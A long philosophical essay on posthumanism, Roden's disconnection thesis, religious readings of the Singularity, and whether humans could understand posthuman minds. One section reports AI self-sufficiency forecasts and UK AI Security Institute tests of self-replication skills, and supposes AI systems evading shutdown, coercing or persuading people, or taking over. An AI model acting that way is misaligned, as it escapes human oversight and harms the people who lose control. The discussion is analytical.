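Roden's case against essences is good, but people can still care about the traits humans share. Zoologists can say that tigers are mostly striped and solitary without claiming that any tiger must be. Likewise, someone who fears the loss of human affection can accept that no single feeling is essential and still think it would be a disaster if most feelings disappeared. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Roden's 2014 book, *Posthuman Life*, endorses his reply to critics who say that posthumans could exist only if humans had an essence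 to lose. He replies that these critics wrongly assume that only differences of essence are significant. But if other differences can be significant, then so can differences in feeling, reason and character, which his definition leaves out.

### The posthuman impasse

Roden's ethical argument begins with a dilemma he calls the posthuman impasse. People may now be developing technologies that will lead to posthumans. If so, they seem obliged to consider whether the result would be good or bad, which Roden calls accounting for it. The stakes are very high, since the result might be a wonderful posthuman world or the death of every human being.

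But accounting may be impossible, because most ethical theories assume a subject whose life can go well or badly for it. Liberals, for instance, value a person's ability to form and revise an idea of a good life. Roden takes up Vinge's suggestion that closely linked minds might have no lasting self, and argues that such a mind might be unable to think of itself as having a life. It would be hard to say whether making such a mind was kind or cruel.

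He illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents run an economy too fast for conscious beings to follow and pulverise inhabited planets for more productive uses. Readers know this future is dreadful because Stross wrote it that way, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them whether their future was dreadful. The alternative is discounting, which means ignoring posthumans and considering only how a technology will affect humans and modestly enhanced people. Roden thinks this would be irresponsible.

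Roden avoids this problem by denying that posthumans must be beyond evaluation. Disconnection consists in independence, which implies nothing about how strange a mind is. He also denies that any mind is beyond human interpretation in principle. But he thinks the morally important features of a disconnection would be diachronically emergent, so people could learn them only by letting the process run. He concludes that anyone with an interest in evaluating posthumans has an interest in making them or becoming one. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden preferred becoming posthuman to watching, because those who took part might help decide what posthuman life would be like.

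This conclusion is much too quick. People have a duty to assess posthumans because they might create them. If everyone refrained, little would be left to assess, just as a couple who decide not to have a child need not find out how that child would have fared. An interest in knowing something also does not justify every way of finding it out, and if creating posthumans led to the death of all humans, no human could complete the assessment.

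Roden could answer that refraining is not a real option. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues in *Posthuman Life* that techniques developed in one field multiply the possibilities in others, so nobody controls where technology as a whole is going. Humanity may already have started on the path to posthumans without knowing it. If so, that is a good reason to look for early signs of disconnection, but not a reason to speed it up.

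### Precaution before the point of no return

Roden considers the objection that working towards a disconnection would be wrong because nobody can show beforehand that it will be safe. This objection relies on precautionary principles, which put the burden of proof on those who want to do something potentially disastrous.

He replies that it depends on how strict the principle is. A version that forbids any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every decision, including the decision to give up a technology, because people depend on their technical systems and abandoning them could also be disastrous. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of harm before anyone acts. But if the effects of disconnection are emergent, that evidence will not exist until the technology is almost ready. For example, nineteenth-century forecasters could not have guessed that the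 abstract logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege would lead to programming languages and change the world. Roden infers that people must become able to recognise dangerous technologies, and that trying to create posthumans is compatible with moderate caution.

The reply works against a ban on all research that might one day contribute to posthumans, but it does not justify producing a disconnection. Even if the evidence appears only when a technology is poised to produce one, people could develop the technology that far, examine it and stop. Boole's readers could not foresee the computer industry, but engineers with a working computer could foresee a good deal. The serious difficulty with this cautious approach is that people may not notice when they have reached the point where they should stop. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares the situation to crossing a bridge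 that people recognise only when they look back from the other side.

Roden's 2011 abstract relied on a stronger claim, that precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case and that speculative posthumanism rules out such knowledge. His later chapter undermines this claim by naming the rapid extinction of all humans as one possible result. People have a reason to avoid extinction even if they don't know whether something worse is possible. A sympathetic but critical blog review, Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, adds that such a catastrophe could destroy the posthuman future as well as the human one, so even someone who longs for strange new minds should want protection against it. The reviewer would also require that posthumans suffer less than people do, and worries most about those that might emerge from military or corporate competition.

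### How the thesis changed

Roden has changed what he means by "disconnection thesis". In the 2011 abstract, it meant the possibility that humans could not understand posthumans or judge their lives by human values. In the published chapter, it meant independence from the Wide Human, and a failure of understanding was only one way this independence might come about. The change made the thesis easier to defend, because posthumans could be independent even if humans understood them perfectly.

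*Posthuman Life* added the requirement that only agents can disconnect. Without it, Roden's definition would absurdly count a phone in a rubbish heap as posthuman because it no longer serves anyone, and a ruined factory because it no longer belongs to an economy.

Roden did not want to limit agency to human-like persons, so he proposed a minimal standard called functional autonomy. An agent in this sense is a system that maintains itself. Its functional autonomy increases as it becomes better able to exploit its surroundings to survive and more useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy by restricting movement, and learning a skill increases it. A being could have a high degree of functional autonomy without a conscience and without answering to anyone's rules. The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Roden should have said more about the difference between an agent and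 a moral agent, since posthumans who were agents but not moral agents might have no place in a moral community.

Functional autonomy excludes the discarded phone, but other trivial cases remain. Suppose that technicians engineer a bacterium for industry, and that the new gene also lets it flourish in the wild. The bacterium once depended on a factory and contributed to it, left as a result of technical alteration, and now feeds and reproduces by itself. It seems to meet every condition, yet nobody would say that the posthuman era had begun. Roden could exclude it by insisting on *powerful* agents, a word that appears in his 2018 statement of speculative posthumanism. But the bacterium is as independent as any machine colony, so he would then be relying on power to make part of the distinction that independence was meant to make.

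In the 2018 paper, Roden questions the standard itself. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter any detail of its structure without losing the ability to alter it again. It would have no fixed body or stable internal state to preserve, so it is unclear what maintaining itself could mean. He concludes that no definition of agency is likely to cover every possible agent, and that the disconnection thesis therefore gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened. He also suspects that the Wide Human is one more way for people to put themselves at the centre of things.

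This is honest, but it weakens his position considerably. The 2013 version gives a rough test that people can apply to a pig, an upload or a colony of machines. The 2018 version offers only the possibility that something might depart without their being able to say what had departed or from where. But Roden admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible, and a test that fails in that extreme case can still work in others.

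### Separation and strangeness

The reviewer at Utopia or Dystopia has a more basic doubt that leaving the Wide Human would make anything less human than a transformation inside it would. Isolation produces difference in biology, as it did among the animals of the Galápagos Islands, but new technology spreads quickly around the world. The largest resources are also inside the human network, so the reviewer expects the strangest changes to begin there. People have been technological creatures since they first made hand tools, and even a radically altered successor might be only the latest stage of that long history.

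History supports part of this objection. For thousands of years before 1492, most peoples of the Americas had no contact with those of Europe and Asia. They had separate languages, crops, tools and institutions, and neither side depended on the other, but both were plainly human. Roden can answer that technical alteration did not cause this separation. But suppose that settlers on Mars receive a gene that protects them from radiation, and that it enables their colony to become self-sufficient. They still speak English and call their grandparents. Read literally, the 2013 definition may well make them posthuman, although almost everything that people value has survived.

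The opposite case is just as possible. In the bleak future that Vinge described, minds with human-level ability serve as obsessive components of larger systems. If those systems still needed human engineers, they would all belong to the Wide Human, and there would be no break by Roden's test.

Roden would probably accept both results, since he set out to define posthumans without deciding whether they would be better or worse. That is a reasonable aim for a definition, but it means that disconnection is neither necessary nor sufficient for the loss that worries most people. A discontinuity could also be real without being absolute, because a machine population could leave the human network completely and still keep the mathematics, jokes and concern for the truth it got from humans.

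### Does any AI meet the test?

In his chapter, Roden said that AI failed the test because it depended on people to build and maintain it and on other human artefacts to power it. In 2026 it still fails for the same reasons, though researchers have begun to ask how long that will last.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes a milestone close to Roden's. A population of AI systems would be self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to operate robots that repaired its buildings and power stations. In time, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and find new materials as the old ones ran out. Cotra says present systems clearly cannot do this, but she thinks they might within five years and more likely than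 not will within ten.

In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining the world's AI systems now takes tens of millions of people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Lee disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee puts the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never will at 10 to 20 per cent. He points out that robots have clumsy hands and break down often, and that much of what chip workers know has never been written down. Cotra expects cleverer software to make better use of the robots and to learn the missing skills by practice or trial and error. Her forecast depends on rapid progress in both software and machinery, so it is more vulnerable than his to a delay in either.

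Other evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes simplified tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and spread across the internet without permission. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to establish themselves on new machines and stay there.

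The institute judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. The AI Security Institute also warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the world or that it would try. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate themselves. These results describe models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

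Even a much higher score would fall short of disconnection. A program that had copied itself onto rented computers might be very hard to switch off, and so outside human control, but it would still depend on people to run the power stations and replace broken chips. Cotra thinks AI systems might even take over the world while still using people for physical work. Roden's test measures dependence, so such systems could still count as "not posthuman" well after people had lost the ability to decide their own future.

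The dependence could fade slowly. Suppose that AI systems now need 20 million people, and that the number halves every year. It would fall below a thousand after 15 years and below one after 25. Cotra thinks the risk would rise well before the number fell below one, because AI systems might be able to coerce or persuade enough people once they needed only a few hundred or a few thousand. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help occasionally, and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

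## Critics who see a religious idea in the break, or no fixed human to break with

Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and Roden disagree about what would survive the arrival of posthumans, but they all treat the question as sensible, which some critics dispute. Scholars of religion and several philosophers argue that the idea of a total break repeats old stories about the end of the world. Other critics argue that "the human" was never a fixed thing, so nobody could break with it or preserve it.

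### An end-time in technical language

The science-fiction author David Brin, who expected a singularity himself, made an early version of the religious comparison in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 exchange. He placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence. For most of history, he wrote, people had sought a higher state of being through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, but in the past century "techno-transcendentalists" had sought it through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and 1950s enthusiasts for nuclear power. He noticed that people with such hopes often felt contempt for the society around them.

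Brin still thought a singularity highly likely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation, and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". This is a reason to hope for a singularity but not evidence that one will happen, so his argument is an example of the habit he had described.

Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, found in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Early believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. In the robotics and AI books, the source of alienation is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The new world is virtual, and people enter it as software. Geraci (2010), in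 *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that Moravec and Kurzweil also expect the dead to return as simulations, and that they think evolution makes the outcome inevitable, much as earlier believers thought God's plan did.

A resemblance could be a coincidence, so Geraci also looked at Japan, which has different religious traditions. Shinto finds spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. This supports Geraci's claim that a culture's religion affects how people receive a technology. It has no bearing on whether a machine could improve itself, which wouldn't depend on the culture's religion.

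Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, also traces the idea to secular sources, namely the American myth of the frontier and Enlightenment theories of progress, in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021). In the eighteenth century, the historian Edward Gibbon described progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity".

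The religious comparison fits the transhumanist promise much better than it fits an absolute break. In the Book of Revelation, the people who enter the New Jerusalem are the same people who suffered beforehand. People would likewise keep their identity through Kurzweil's merger and Moravec's uploads, but a break that no one's identity survived would save nobody. Christian texts also describe the world after the end in great detail, as Krüger observes, whereas Vinge thought that what came after the Singularity was hidden. In ThePrint's excerpt from a later book, Geraci distinguishes stories that merely end the world from truly apocalyptic ones, which go on to a better world that cures the believers' alienation. The absolute break is not apocalyptic by that standard, because no believers would survive it to be cured.

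The idea of an absolute break is close to the doctrine that God is beyond human understanding. Kurzweil advised people to squint at the Singularity out of the corner of their eyes, as they would at the sun. Krüger cites the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who compares this to Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century complaint that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul.

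### A future with nothing in it

Michael Hauskeller, the philosopher who doubts that uploads would have experiences, argues in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine that people can judge one outcome more likely than another only if they have observations to go on and some facts that hold both before and after the Singularity. Taken literally, the claim of a hidden future rules out such facts, because the world after the Singularity would have nothing in common with the present one. Nobody could say whether people were more likely to become immortal masters of the universe or to be enslaved or exterminated by their machines. The future would be "a perfect blank", like death, onto which people could project whatever they hoped or feared.

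Hauskeller's conclusion follows from the premise, and it is a problem for both enthusiasts and pessimists. Someone who believes in an absolute break cannot also promise that it will end disease, because that promise assumes there will still be patients to cure. They also cannot warn that it will probably kill everyone. The argument also explains Sandberg's complaint that declaring the future unpredictable ends inquiry much as an appeal to God's will does.

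But Hauskeller takes the premise partly from the word "singularity", which he says suggests a world radically different from everything people have known. Vinge meant something milder, and Hauskeller himself mentions one thing that would last, "a legacy of overcoming our limitations". If that survived, the future would not be completely unfamiliar. The argument therefore counts against the claim of an absolute break, but not against claims of a lesser one.

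Hauskeller also notes that people who extrapolate exponential progress assume that tomorrow will resemble today, just as people who expect steady progress do. They rely on this continuity to predict when the Singularity will come, and some of them then deny that any continuity remains afterwards. The two positions are compatible, since a steadily growing load can suddenly break a bridge. But an engineer who can predict that the bridge will break also knows that the pieces will fall, so even a sudden break can leave some continuity.

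### The Singularity as an event

In *Transhumanism*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, Michael Gilbert Sherbert (2024) criticises Kurzweil for specifying what will arrive and when. Sherbert draws on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, for whom a true event is something nobody could have seen coming. Derrida used "messianic" for a general openness to whoever or whatever may arrive, whereas a messianism specifies the saviour, as Christianity does with Jesus and Marxism with the revolutionary working class. Kurzweil specifies a non-biological superintelligence and the year 2045, which Sherbert thinks turns this openness into dogma.

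Sherbert makes two objections to the dogma. One is that a singularity is incomprehensible by definition, so Kurzweil contradicts himself when he claims to know when it will come and what it will bring. The other is that a prediction presented as certain can help bring about what it describes, by persuading people that they have nothing left to decide. Sherbert points out that Kurzweil calls the Singularity inevitable but also writes that the fate of the universe is "a decision yet to be made". He would prefer people to see the Singularity as what Derrida called a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that can mean a remedy or a poison.

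The objection about decisions is a good one. A government that thought superintelligence was certain to arrive would see little point in debating whether to permit it, and a company building it could say that someone else would build it anyway. The objection from the definition is weaker, because the meaning of a borrowed word doesn't determine what people can know about machines. People can also know when something will happen without knowing what it will be like, as voters know the date of an election before they know who will win.

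Sherbert's alternative has a drawback too. He wants the Singularity to remain undecidable, an event that is always still to come, so no missed date could count against it. Kurzweil names a year, 2045, and could turn out to be wrong, which makes his claim more like an ordinary forecast, whatever his tone.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Geraci, Krüger and Sherbert all decline to judge whether the Singularity will happen. Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which divides the typical end-time story into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. All six appear in discussions of AI. Thelot infers that policymakers need not give warnings about AI much weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal.

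That conclusion does not follow. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. An astronomer who discovered such an asteroid would have to tell a story with most of the six stages, and a sensible government would judge her warning by checking her measurements, not by tracing the story's literary influences. The match with AI is also partly artificial, because Thelot's account combines the optimists' prophecy that technology will free people from their bodies with the pessimists' threat of extinction, and a person can believe either without the other.

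The record of failed predictions is a better argument. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events, most of them related to Judaism, Christianity or Islam. So many failures are a reason to distrust anyone who announces a date for the end of the world. But they are weaker evidence against a prediction about computers that doesn't depend on interpreting scripture. Such a list also couldn't include a prediction of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

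Forecasters' motives deserve similar suspicion. Krüger writes that Pattie Maes, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1993 that almost all the futurists she looked at expected technology to defeat death around the time they themselves would turn 70. Krüger also cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 257 predictions about AI, in which most experts and most non-experts expected general AI in 15 to 20 years.

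The two findings address different questions and suggest different motives. Suppose one forecaster is 30 and another is 60. If both wanted to be saved before they died, they would choose dates about 40 and 10 years away. If both wanted a date close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check soon, they would both say 15 or 20 years. The predictions could still be true, but in either case they are poor evidence, because the forecasters would have made them whatever the facts were.

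In his reply to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he had taken up the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". When he read Yudkowsky's argument that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, he wanted to agree, but he noted that many successful ideologies combine those two claims, whether or not they are true. He added that the claims are sometimes true, and that people have to compare events with the scenarios they have imagined. Vinge's admission does not remove his bias, but other people can make that comparison without trusting him.

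### Telling a forecast from a faith

A forecaster has to do more than give a date or list signs. They also have to say what would count as failure, and lose confidence if it happens. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When Christ did not appear, some of them decided that the date had been right and that he had begun a new task in heaven, where nobody could check. Revelation lists many signs that will come before the end, as Krüger points out, but that does not make it a forecast.

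Vinge offered something of each kind. His range of dates, 2005 to 2030, is definite enough for a calendar to refute. In his 1998 replies he also listed symptoms to watch for:

- Engineers would build the most powerful software with non-deterministic methods like those of biology. Within ten or fifteen years, people might best describe such systems as they describe animals.
- The most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.
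- Technology would cause persistent unemployment, and would not merely move jobs from one sector to another.

For the case of failure, he asked readers to imagine that it is 2050, that nothing he predicted has happened, and that they have to explain why it was always impossible. His own explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computer hardware improves exponentially. According to the counterpoint, the most that software can achieve grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power:

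S = k log₁₀H,

where S is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. If k is 1, hardware a thousand times as powerful as a starting level of 1 gives software a score of 3. Hardware a million times as powerful gives 6, and a billion times gives 9. Each thousandfold improvement adds the same 3 points, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

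If the counterpoint were true, attempts to build very large computer systems would keep ending in disaster. Vinge saw that some would also fail on the way to a Singularity, so a few disasters would prove little. A symptom is useful only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other. The biological methods are a better test, and so far the results support him. Since about 2012, the leading AI systems have been networks of artificial neurons, loosely modelled on the brain, which developers train instead of writing out every rule. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the same methods also do ordinary tasks such as sorting photographs, and they could stop improving before they produce anything superhuman.

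Kurzweil also gives dates and milestones and evaluates his past predictions, but he is less clear about what would prove him wrong. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. According to Geraci, Kurzweil attributes such doubts to a linear view of history. Even if he is right about why critics disagree, he still has to answer their arguments. Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky behaved more like ordinary forecasters. Krüger reports that both became more cautious with age, and that in their latest estimates neither expected superhuman AI before 2050.

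Vinge's symptoms might show that superhuman intelligence was on its way, but they couldn't be used to test for an absolute break, because they would look the same whether the new minds kept every human value or none. The claim that nobody can know anything about the aftermath can't be tested beforehand either. Someone living after the Singularity could refute it by finding an earlier prediction that had come true by more than luck. It can be reasonable to forecast superhuman machines, but the religious critics have a point that certainty about an absolute break rests on faith.

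### A human that was never fixed

The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles questions whether there is a fixed human for the Singularity to end. *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) tells three connected histories. One is about how people came to think of information as separate from the material that carries it, and another is about the cyborg, a combination of organism and machine. In the third, "a historically specific construction called the human" gives way to another called the posthuman (quoted in reading notes by ahorbinski, 2014).

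The construction she means is the independent individual who owns himself and acts by his own will. She thinks this description fitted, at best, the small part of humanity that had enough wealth, power and leisure to see itself that way. The posthuman is likewise a way of seeing people, not a new kind of being, so her title can use the past tense even though no superhuman machine exists.

In the prologue to *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles asks the reader to imagine sitting alone with two computer terminals. Each connects to someone in another room, and the reader must work out from their typed replies which is the man and which is the woman. This is a version of the "imitation game" that Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge may also have to tell a person from a machine. Hayles argues that anyone who plays has already become posthuman, whatever they guess, because they have joined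 a circuit with the machine and accepted a separation between a body and its words on a screen.

The Stanford web page *Posthumanity* reproduces Hayles's summary of the posthuman outlook. In this view, the body is the first prosthesis that people learn to use, so adding others only continues a process that began before birth, and there are no "absolute demarcations" between a biological organism and a mechanism. Hayles does not accept all of this outlook. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice* quotes her "nightmare" of posthumans who regard their bodies as "fashion accessories", and her hope for a version that uses information technology without the dream of "disembodied immortality".

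The historian Bruce Mazlish reached a related conclusion in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). Freud had claimed that science dealt three blows to human pride. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed people among the animals, and Freud himself argued that people are not masters of their own minds. Mazlish described each blow as the loss of a supposed gap and argued that people should now give up a fourth, between themselves and machines. He pointed out that humans evolved together with their tools, and that scientists use many of the same concepts to explain brains and machines. He thought that people's reluctance to accept this caused much of their distrust of technology.

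If Hayles and Mazlish are right, no sharp line separates humans from machines, so the break could not be absolute, and the machines that came after it would already be related to us. But Kurzweil's claim that a merged civilisation would still be human is also open to question, because Hayles could ask which idea of the human he means. If eighteenth-century engineers had preserved their society's ideal of the rational man of property, they would have left out most of the people alive at the time. Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information also belongs to the history Hayles describes, so he cannot assume that uploading would preserve what people have always taken themselves to be.

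### Leaving a category with blurred edges

Something can fall clearly outside a category even if the category has no exact boundary. No non-human mother ever gave birth to the first human, yet everyone alive descends through an unbroken chain of parents from fish, which were clearly not human. Likewise, a machine descended from human work could be plainly non-human even if nobody could say when its line had stopped being human. Roden's account, which also does not rely on a human essence, allows for this kind of departure.

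Changing a concept is also different from changing the thing it describes. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, but this did not change Pluto itself. People in 1750 and people today may disagree about what a human is, but both need sleep and grieve for their children. Hayles could answer that people, unlike Pluto, respond to ideas about themselves. A woman whose society treats her as an independent person can vote, sue and sign contracts, and she may come to think of herself differently. This is true, but she is still the same kind of animal as her great-grandmother. A being that never slept and had no children would differ from both women in ways that a new definition could not produce.

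Mazlish's argument has a similar limit. People and oak trees are related, as Darwin argued, but they are not alike. Similarly, people and superintelligent machines could obey the same laws, and scientists could explain both in the same terms, even if they differed more than people and dogs do. The continuity Mazlish describes rules out the claim that people and such machines would have nothing in common, but it allows almost any smaller difference.

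A transhumanist can also defend a more modest version of the promise to preserve the human. She could list what she wants to keep, such as her childhood memories, her love for particular people and her sense of humour, instead of talking about "the human". Someone who expects a break could list what he thinks will disappear. They could then argue about each item without first agreeing on what a human is.

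## Whether a human could understand a posthuman mind

To argue about which human traits a posthuman would keep, people need some idea of what its mind would be like. Vinge doubted they could form such an idea, and often compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge said a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

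No amount of exposure to questions would teach a goldfish what a question is, because it lacks the ability to form the idea. If people similarly lacked an ability needed to understand a posthuman mind, more information and time would not help them either. But this comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that no mind can understand anything far above it, and those assumptions need an argument.

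Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the comparison on the Extropians' mailing list. Hal Finney, a software developer, replaced the goldfish with an insect and pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so we learn little from their failure to understand people. But insects do have a model of the world, built into their instincts. A butterfly treats people as large animals to avoid, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model is accurate, though limited. The models of lice and cockroaches work well enough for them to thrive alongside people. Finney concluded that humans might grasp simple things about how posthumans behave without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

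This understanding would be very limited. A butterfly flees both a collector with a net and a child who wants to let it out of a window. Its instincts also took many generations to form, and people would have no such history with posthumans. But people can reason about things they have never met, and Hanson based his reply to Vinge on that ability.

### One threshold or several

Hanson denied that creatures stand on a single scale of intelligence, each unable to understand anything much higher. He thought the important step in recent evolution was general language, which may have grown out of keeping track of who said what about whom in large tribes. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones. A monkey with ten alarm calls can send only ten messages, whereas a child who can say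 "Anna thinks Ben is lying" can also say "Carl knows Anna thinks Ben is lying", and there is no longest sentence of this kind. On Hanson's view, people and posthumans would both be general in this sense, while goldfish are not.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post from July of the same year, Hanson (1998) argued that the sciences of mind already allow people to imagine "a zoo of possible minds", each with its own strengths and weaknesses. In his view, anyone who expects incomprehensible posthumans has to suppose that the world will start producing minds outside this zoo before it has built many of those inside, and that the unimaginable minds will be the ones that matter. Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most successful minds, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to them.

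Hanson is right that the goldfish comparison assumes a ladder without arguing for it. But the fact that humans have crossed one threshold does not show that there are no others. Chimpanzees make tools and deceive their rivals, which goldfish cannot do, and a chimpanzee able to theorise might have thought these abilities marked the last important threshold. Hanson needs a reason to think that general language is the final one, and the theory of computation seems to provide it.

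### The argument from universal computation

In 1936 Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one of them, given the right instructions, could imitate all the others. According to the Church-Turing thesis, it could also carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense apart from its limited memory, and so is a person with enough pencils and paper.

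Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, inferred that superintelligences could differ from people only as a computer with a lot of memory differs from one with a little. He saw no evidence of a difference in kind above humanity, like the one between a wristwatch and a computer. He imagined a newborn superintelligence that found everything humans had ever learned as obvious as counting. It would discover new truths much sooner than people could, but a broad-minded human with enough time might still understand them. In a remark that Hanson quotes, Sullivan also called believers in incomprehensible AI inconsistent, because they rely on the Church-Turing thesis to argue that a machine can think and then assume that this machine will do something no universal computer can do.

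In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more broadly that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being can explain. A superhuman mind might have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own by using computers. Deutsch thinks that claiming part of the world is beyond human explanation in some deeper way amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

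These arguments move from computing to understanding, but a person can compute without understanding. John Searle gave the best-known example in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Likewise, if a posthuman's mind were a program, a clerk could work through it by hand without understanding any of its thoughts. He would also need about 63,000 years to reach the posthuman's first word, if each word took two trillion arithmetical steps and he did one step a second without sleeping.

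Deutsch can reply that people understand things by creating explanations, which the clerk does not do. That is a reasonable view of understanding, but Turing's proof that one machine can imitate all the others no longer directly supports it. Nobody has proved that one kind of mind can explain everything. Doubting that one kind can isn't superstitious, since goldfish will never learn the laws of physics even though those laws apply in their bowls.

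Deutsch answers the goldfish comparison well by pointing out that goldfish explain nothing, while people have explained things as remote from their daily lives as the interiors of stars. This is strong evidence that people can understand a great deal, but weaker evidence that they can understand everything, because they could not list the ideas they are unable to form.

### A lifetime and a brain's memory

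Even if people can understand everything in principle, perhaps no individual has the time or memory to do it. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford et al., 2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which several factors interacted. For example, a drug might help old people but not young ones, though only if they were women who took it with food. People became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting factors rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance.

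People can work around this limit by grouping things together. Once a reader knows what inflation is, she can think about it without keeping thousands of prices in mind. Diagrams and notes also help. People who can consider only about four factors at once may therefore still be able to learn ideas that involve many more. The limit would be a permanent barrier only for an idea that nobody could divide into smaller parts. Such ideas may exist, but it is hard to give an example.

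Hanson's answer to individual limits was that groups already understand things that none of their members do. Sullivan made the same point in the debate conducted by Finney and colleagues, remarking that no single person was said to understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel fully. He regarded companies as existing superintelligences. This works well for an aircraft, because somebody at the company can find out why an engine failed. It works less well when the parts make sense only together. If one person hears the first half of a joke and another hears the punchline, neither gets the joke, even though the pair have heard all of it. Talking can fix this, but only because the joke is short enough for one of them to remember.

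Time could be a barrier even if every posthuman idea were easy to follow. Suppose posthumans wrote as much new science each day as a human could master in a forty-year career. After a year, a student would be 365 careers behind. She could understand any page she chose but could never learn the whole of posthuman science. Many people are already in a similar position with human science, though people don't usually call it incomprehensible.

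### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge noticed that Hanson's contributors mostly objected to his own claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his earlier conversations, people had more often doubted that machines could equal human minds at all. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that anyone with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way. He fell back on a milder claim he still found very credible, that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, but said his intuition still supported the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

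Vinge admitted that this intuition depended partly on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. Hanson replied on the mailing list that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He also granted that higher technologies might allow some styles of cognition radically different from ours.

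Vinge conceded a great deal in the mild version, which compares how hard progress is to understand at different stages and makes no claim about minds. Quantum mechanics is already harder to understand than the steam engine, yet thousands of students learn it every year. The word "qualitatively" is meant to rule out such ordinary cases, but Vinge did not say how to tell a difference in quality from a very large difference in degree.

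Vinge conceded that, over the previous five or ten years, he had found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no cleverer than a person. It would make decisions using the results of vast unconscious processes, much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge referred to Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simpler agents. People already rely on unconscious processes to some extent, since they can recognise a friend's face without knowing how.

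If Vinge was right about this, humans could talk with the part of a posthuman that makes decisions and follow its reasons. Those reasons might often end in "it seemed right", and the posthuman might know no more than the humans about where that intuition came from. This lack of understanding would not set posthumans apart from people, because both would be partly mysterious to themselves.

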